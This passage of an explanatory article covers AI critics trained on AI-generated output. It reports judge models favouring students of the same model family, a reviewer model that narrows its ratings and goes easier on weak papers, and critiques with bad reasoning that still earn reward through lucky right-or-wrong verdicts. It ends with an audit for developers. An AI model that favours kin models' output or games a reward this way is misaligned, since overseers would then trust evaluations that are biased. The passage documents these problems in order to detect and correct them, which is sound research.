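The bias did not appear in every pair of models. The score was about zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so either Gemini is unusual or the other two write so similarly that each favours the other's student too. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified a student's teacher 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the bias seems to come from style.

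The bias was smallest for maths and larger for writing and other tasks with more than one good answer. It was also much smaller when students learned from a teacher's preferences (5.2%) than when they copied its text (23.6%), so it is mainly a concern for critics that copy a teacher's critiques. It may have inflated CriticGen's results, since GPT-5 was both its teacher and its judge.

### Narrower judgments

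The best evidence on lost variety comes from *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, a September 2026 study of peer review. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on official reviews from the 2018 to 2023 ICLR conferences and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four more models on different mixtures of the model's reviews and the official ones. All four had the same starting model, number of training reviews, filtering and training settings, and each reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers.

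| Generated reviews in the training data | Entropy of ratings | Reviews giving a 6 | Reviews giving a 3 | Distance between reviews of one paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31 | 33.4% | 20.1% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 2.14 | 43.3% | 8.9% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | – | about 40% | – | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 2.18 | 40.0% | 11.2% | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Entropy is high when a model uses many ratings about equally often. A fall from 2.31 to 2.18 is like going from about 5.0 equally common ratings to about 4.5. The last two columns use embeddings to measure how much the reviews differ in meaning. Reviews of the same paper became about 11% more alike, and reviews of different papers about 5% more alike.

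Most of the change in ratings came with the first third of generated data. Entropy was slightly lower at 33% than at 100%. But reviews of the same paper grew steadily more alike, so a developer who looked only at ratings would wrongly conclude that further generated data did no harm.

The judgments became narrower but only slightly less accurate. The share of ratings that exactly matched an official one fell from 74.55% to 72.53%, and the average distance from the official ratings hardly changed. Some of the narrowing could be an improvement, because some differences between reviews of the same paper may be noise.

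However, the model became more lenient with weak papers, which is not visible in the averages. When the official rating was 3, the share of generated ratings that were 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%, and exact matches fell from 36.0% to 21.8%. This is worrying because a critic should have most to say about weak papers. In one published example, the model trained only on generated reviews kept repeating that a paper's results "are not convincing enough", while the model trained on official reviews named several separate weaknesses. Nobody checked systematically whether valid criticisms had disappeared, and the distances may partly reflect wording.

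In a second round, the researchers compared successors of the 0% model with successors of the 33% model. When the new training data were all official reviews, the two groups' reviews of the same paper were about equally varied. When 33%, 66% and 100% of the data were generated, the 33% model's successors wrote reviews that were 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% closer together than those of the 0% model's successors. Each model also generated the reviews used to train its own successors, so the difference reflects those reviews as well as the starting model.

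They also tried to repair the 100% model without retraining it. Using 500 papers, they measured the average difference between the model's internal state when reading official reviews and when reading its own, then added a fraction of that difference to its internal state as it wrote. Exact matches recovered to 73.42% and entropy to 2.20, but reviews of the same paper became even more alike, as the distance between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132. This partial repair still needed 500 official reviews. The study covers one model family, one field and two rounds, so the numbers may not apply to critics of code or maths.

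### What breaks the circle

The best protection is to check critiques against facts that don't depend on a model's judgment. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of the teacher's verdict. CriticGPT's planted bugs served the same purpose, and SCRIT's reference solutions kept three rounds of self-training from depending only on the model's own judgment. But these facts protect only the parts of a critique they can check. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that random guessing gets a right-or-wrong verdict correct half the time, so many critiques with bad reasoning still earn a reward.

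Including real data in the mix also helps, but it doesn't fully prevent the problem. A round of training on official reviews removed most traces of earlier training on generated ones, but a mixture that was two thirds official still narrowed the ratings. Real data may also become harder to find. The researchers call their reviews "official" rather than "human" because some reviewers may have used AI to write them.

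Another reply is that the critic doesn't have to be as good as the solver. The AIME results in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026) already supported this. In the paper's other experiments, a 3.8-billion-parameter model critiqued the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family on science questions (GPQA Diamond) and instruction-following tasks (IFEval), and the larger model then revised its answers.

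| Test | Solver alone | With weak critiques | With the worst critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.5% | 52.0% | – |
| GPQA Diamond, best of 16 attempts | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval, one attempt | 61.6% | 72.1% | – |
| IFEval, best of 16 attempts | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

The gain from one attempt at GPQA Diamond is about three of its 198 questions. The best-of-16 gains are larger, but a question counts as solved if any of the 16 attempts is right, and in practice somebody has to identify the right one. The last column uses critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even these raised the IFEval score by 10 points, so most of the IFEval gain probably comes from having a second try. On GPQA Diamond they removed the gain, so the content of the critique did matter there.

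The researchers then trained solvers to give the improved answers without seeing a critique. IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On other GPQA questions, a smaller solver's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. A weak critic can evidently help a stronger solver, but this training relied on an answer key to separate the critic's good advice from its bad.

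All of these replies are weakest for tasks with no checkable answer, such as essays, advice and reviews of research. For these tasks, a model supplies the filter, the reward and often the final score, and judges also favour their own students most on them. Factual questions can be nearly as hard to check. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped much more in maths and logic than in factual recall, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Human critiques, which EnGRICH uses, are the main outside evidence left for such tasks, though people also miss faults.

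### A short audit

A developer can look for all three harms with a few hundred answers kept out of training.

1. **Trace the judgments.** List which model wrote each set of answers, critiques, filter decisions and test scores. Mark any that belong to the same family or learned from each other's output.
2. **Check for copied mistakes.** Take 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, with their status established by tests, references or careful human checking. Score the teacher, the critic and the critic's original model on them. Suppose the teacher misses 30 of the errors, the critic misses 35, and 28 of these are the same. Independent misses would overlap on only about 10. If the original model caught most of those 28, the critic probably learned to miss them from its teacher. If it missed them too, they may just be hard.
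3. **Check for shared blind spots.** Compare the critic's miss rates on 50 errors from its usual solver and 50 equally hard ones from an unrelated solver. That is enough to tell a 20% miss rate from a 60% one, though not from 25%.
4. **Check for lost variety.** Have the critic write three critiques of each of 50 answers, and have people count the distinct valid faults. Compare the totals with those of the previous version and of human critics, and look at the worst answers separately.
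5. **Change the judge.** Repeat the final evaluation with a judge unrelated to the teacher or the critic. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) offers a sensible rule, which is to report a bias only if the judge differs from an unrelated one in the predicted direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
6. **Repeat after every round of training.** Use the same answers each time, plus some new errors from the latest solver. If the critic misses more errors or finds fewer distinct faults, go back to the previous version and add human critiques or answers with known faults before continuing.
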